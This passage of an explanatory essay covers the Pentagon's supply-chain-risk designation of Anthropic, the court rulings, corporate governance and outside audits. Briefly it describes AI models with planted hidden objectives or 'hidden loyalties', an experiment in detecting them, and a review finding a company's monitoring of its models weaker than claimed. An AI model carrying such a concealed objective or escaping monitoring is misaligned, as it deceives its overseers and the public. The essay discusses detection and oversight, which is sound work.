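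On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks enough, even without a bad motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

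The judges also differed on whether Anthropic had a technical means of enforcing the two limits. Lin treated them as contract terms that it had no such means to enforce, while Katsas thought the company could enforce them through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic could not alter a model the Pentagon was already running but could train the next one to refuse. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and those tests should reveal many such refusals but might miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

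Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The National Law Review's analysis partly supports this concern, since a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might also qualify as a risk. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court has not announced a decision, so the designation stands.

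Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, although RedState reports that the company had allowed it. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### A check or an unelected veto?

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case against Anthropic on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. He argues that voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him, and that a company that forbids surveillance could later forbid a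 use needed to defend the country.

But Anthropic refused only to supply its own product for these two purposes. The Pentagon could still use other companies' AI for them, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When the government can buy elsewhere, a company's refusal is much weaker than a veto, so it is also a weak check. Buying from several companies protects an army against a hidden loyalty in any one company's AI, but it also lets a president look for the most compliant supplier. If only one company could do the work, its refusal would bind the government, and its chief executive would hold a power that belongs to elected officials.

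How often companies refuse will depend on the penalty. Suppose a company earns 2 per cent of its revenue from the military and another 20 per cent from firms that hold military contracts. It might give up the 2 per cent on principle, but few boards would risk all 22 per cent. Hegseth's February order threatened the larger loss, and Lin ruled it unlawful. The surviving designation covers only work for the Pentagon. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so it can bear the loss of that work, but a smaller supplier might not be able to.

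Congress could settle much of the argument by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind every supplier and answer the objection that companies hold a private veto. But the president could veto the bill, and courts might seldom learn of violations in classified operations. Until such a law exists, a company's refusal can at least reveal a disagreement that the public would otherwise not have heard about.

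### Checks inside the companies

A company that restrains a president also needs restraints on its own leaders. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that the most advanced systems will operate first inside the companies that build them, where outsiders cannot see them. They recommend written rules on which employees may use a powerful internal model and for what, a team to enforce those rules, and a separate board to oversee decisions about the model's use. They also recommend that companies share information about these models with selected government agencies. Forethought adds that security measures must apply even to the most senior executives, and that different teams should control different stages of a model's development so that no one person could insert a hidden loyalty.

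These checks work only if somebody can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 divides control between two groups, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

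The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want to drop its limits on military use to increase profit. It gives public shareholders almost no power to stop the founders, so the trust is mainly responsible for doing so. Neither the trustees nor the founders answer to voters. Trustees without shares have less to gain from a rising share price, but they must be willing to confront people who know far more about the company's models than they do. The trust's power has no end date, though the rules behind it can be amended.

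### What outside reviewers can see

Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties and tell the public or the legislature what they find. Their chances of success depend heavily on what they can access. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought builds on, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

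METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, received internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers speed up, which is plausible because the evidence might reveal research methods. Still, the redactions left the public relying on METR's word for the most important part of the assessment.

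METR's separate review of Anthropic's risk report, in October, shows why even partial access is useful to outsiders. After reading examples withheld from the public version, METR published its conclusion that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Neither review was an audit for hidden loyalties, and both relied on material that Anthropic chose to provide. An executive who wanted to conceal such a loyalty could withhold the relevant files. A legal right of access for auditors would make that harder, and would protect the public best if the auditors also reported to legislators from more than one party.
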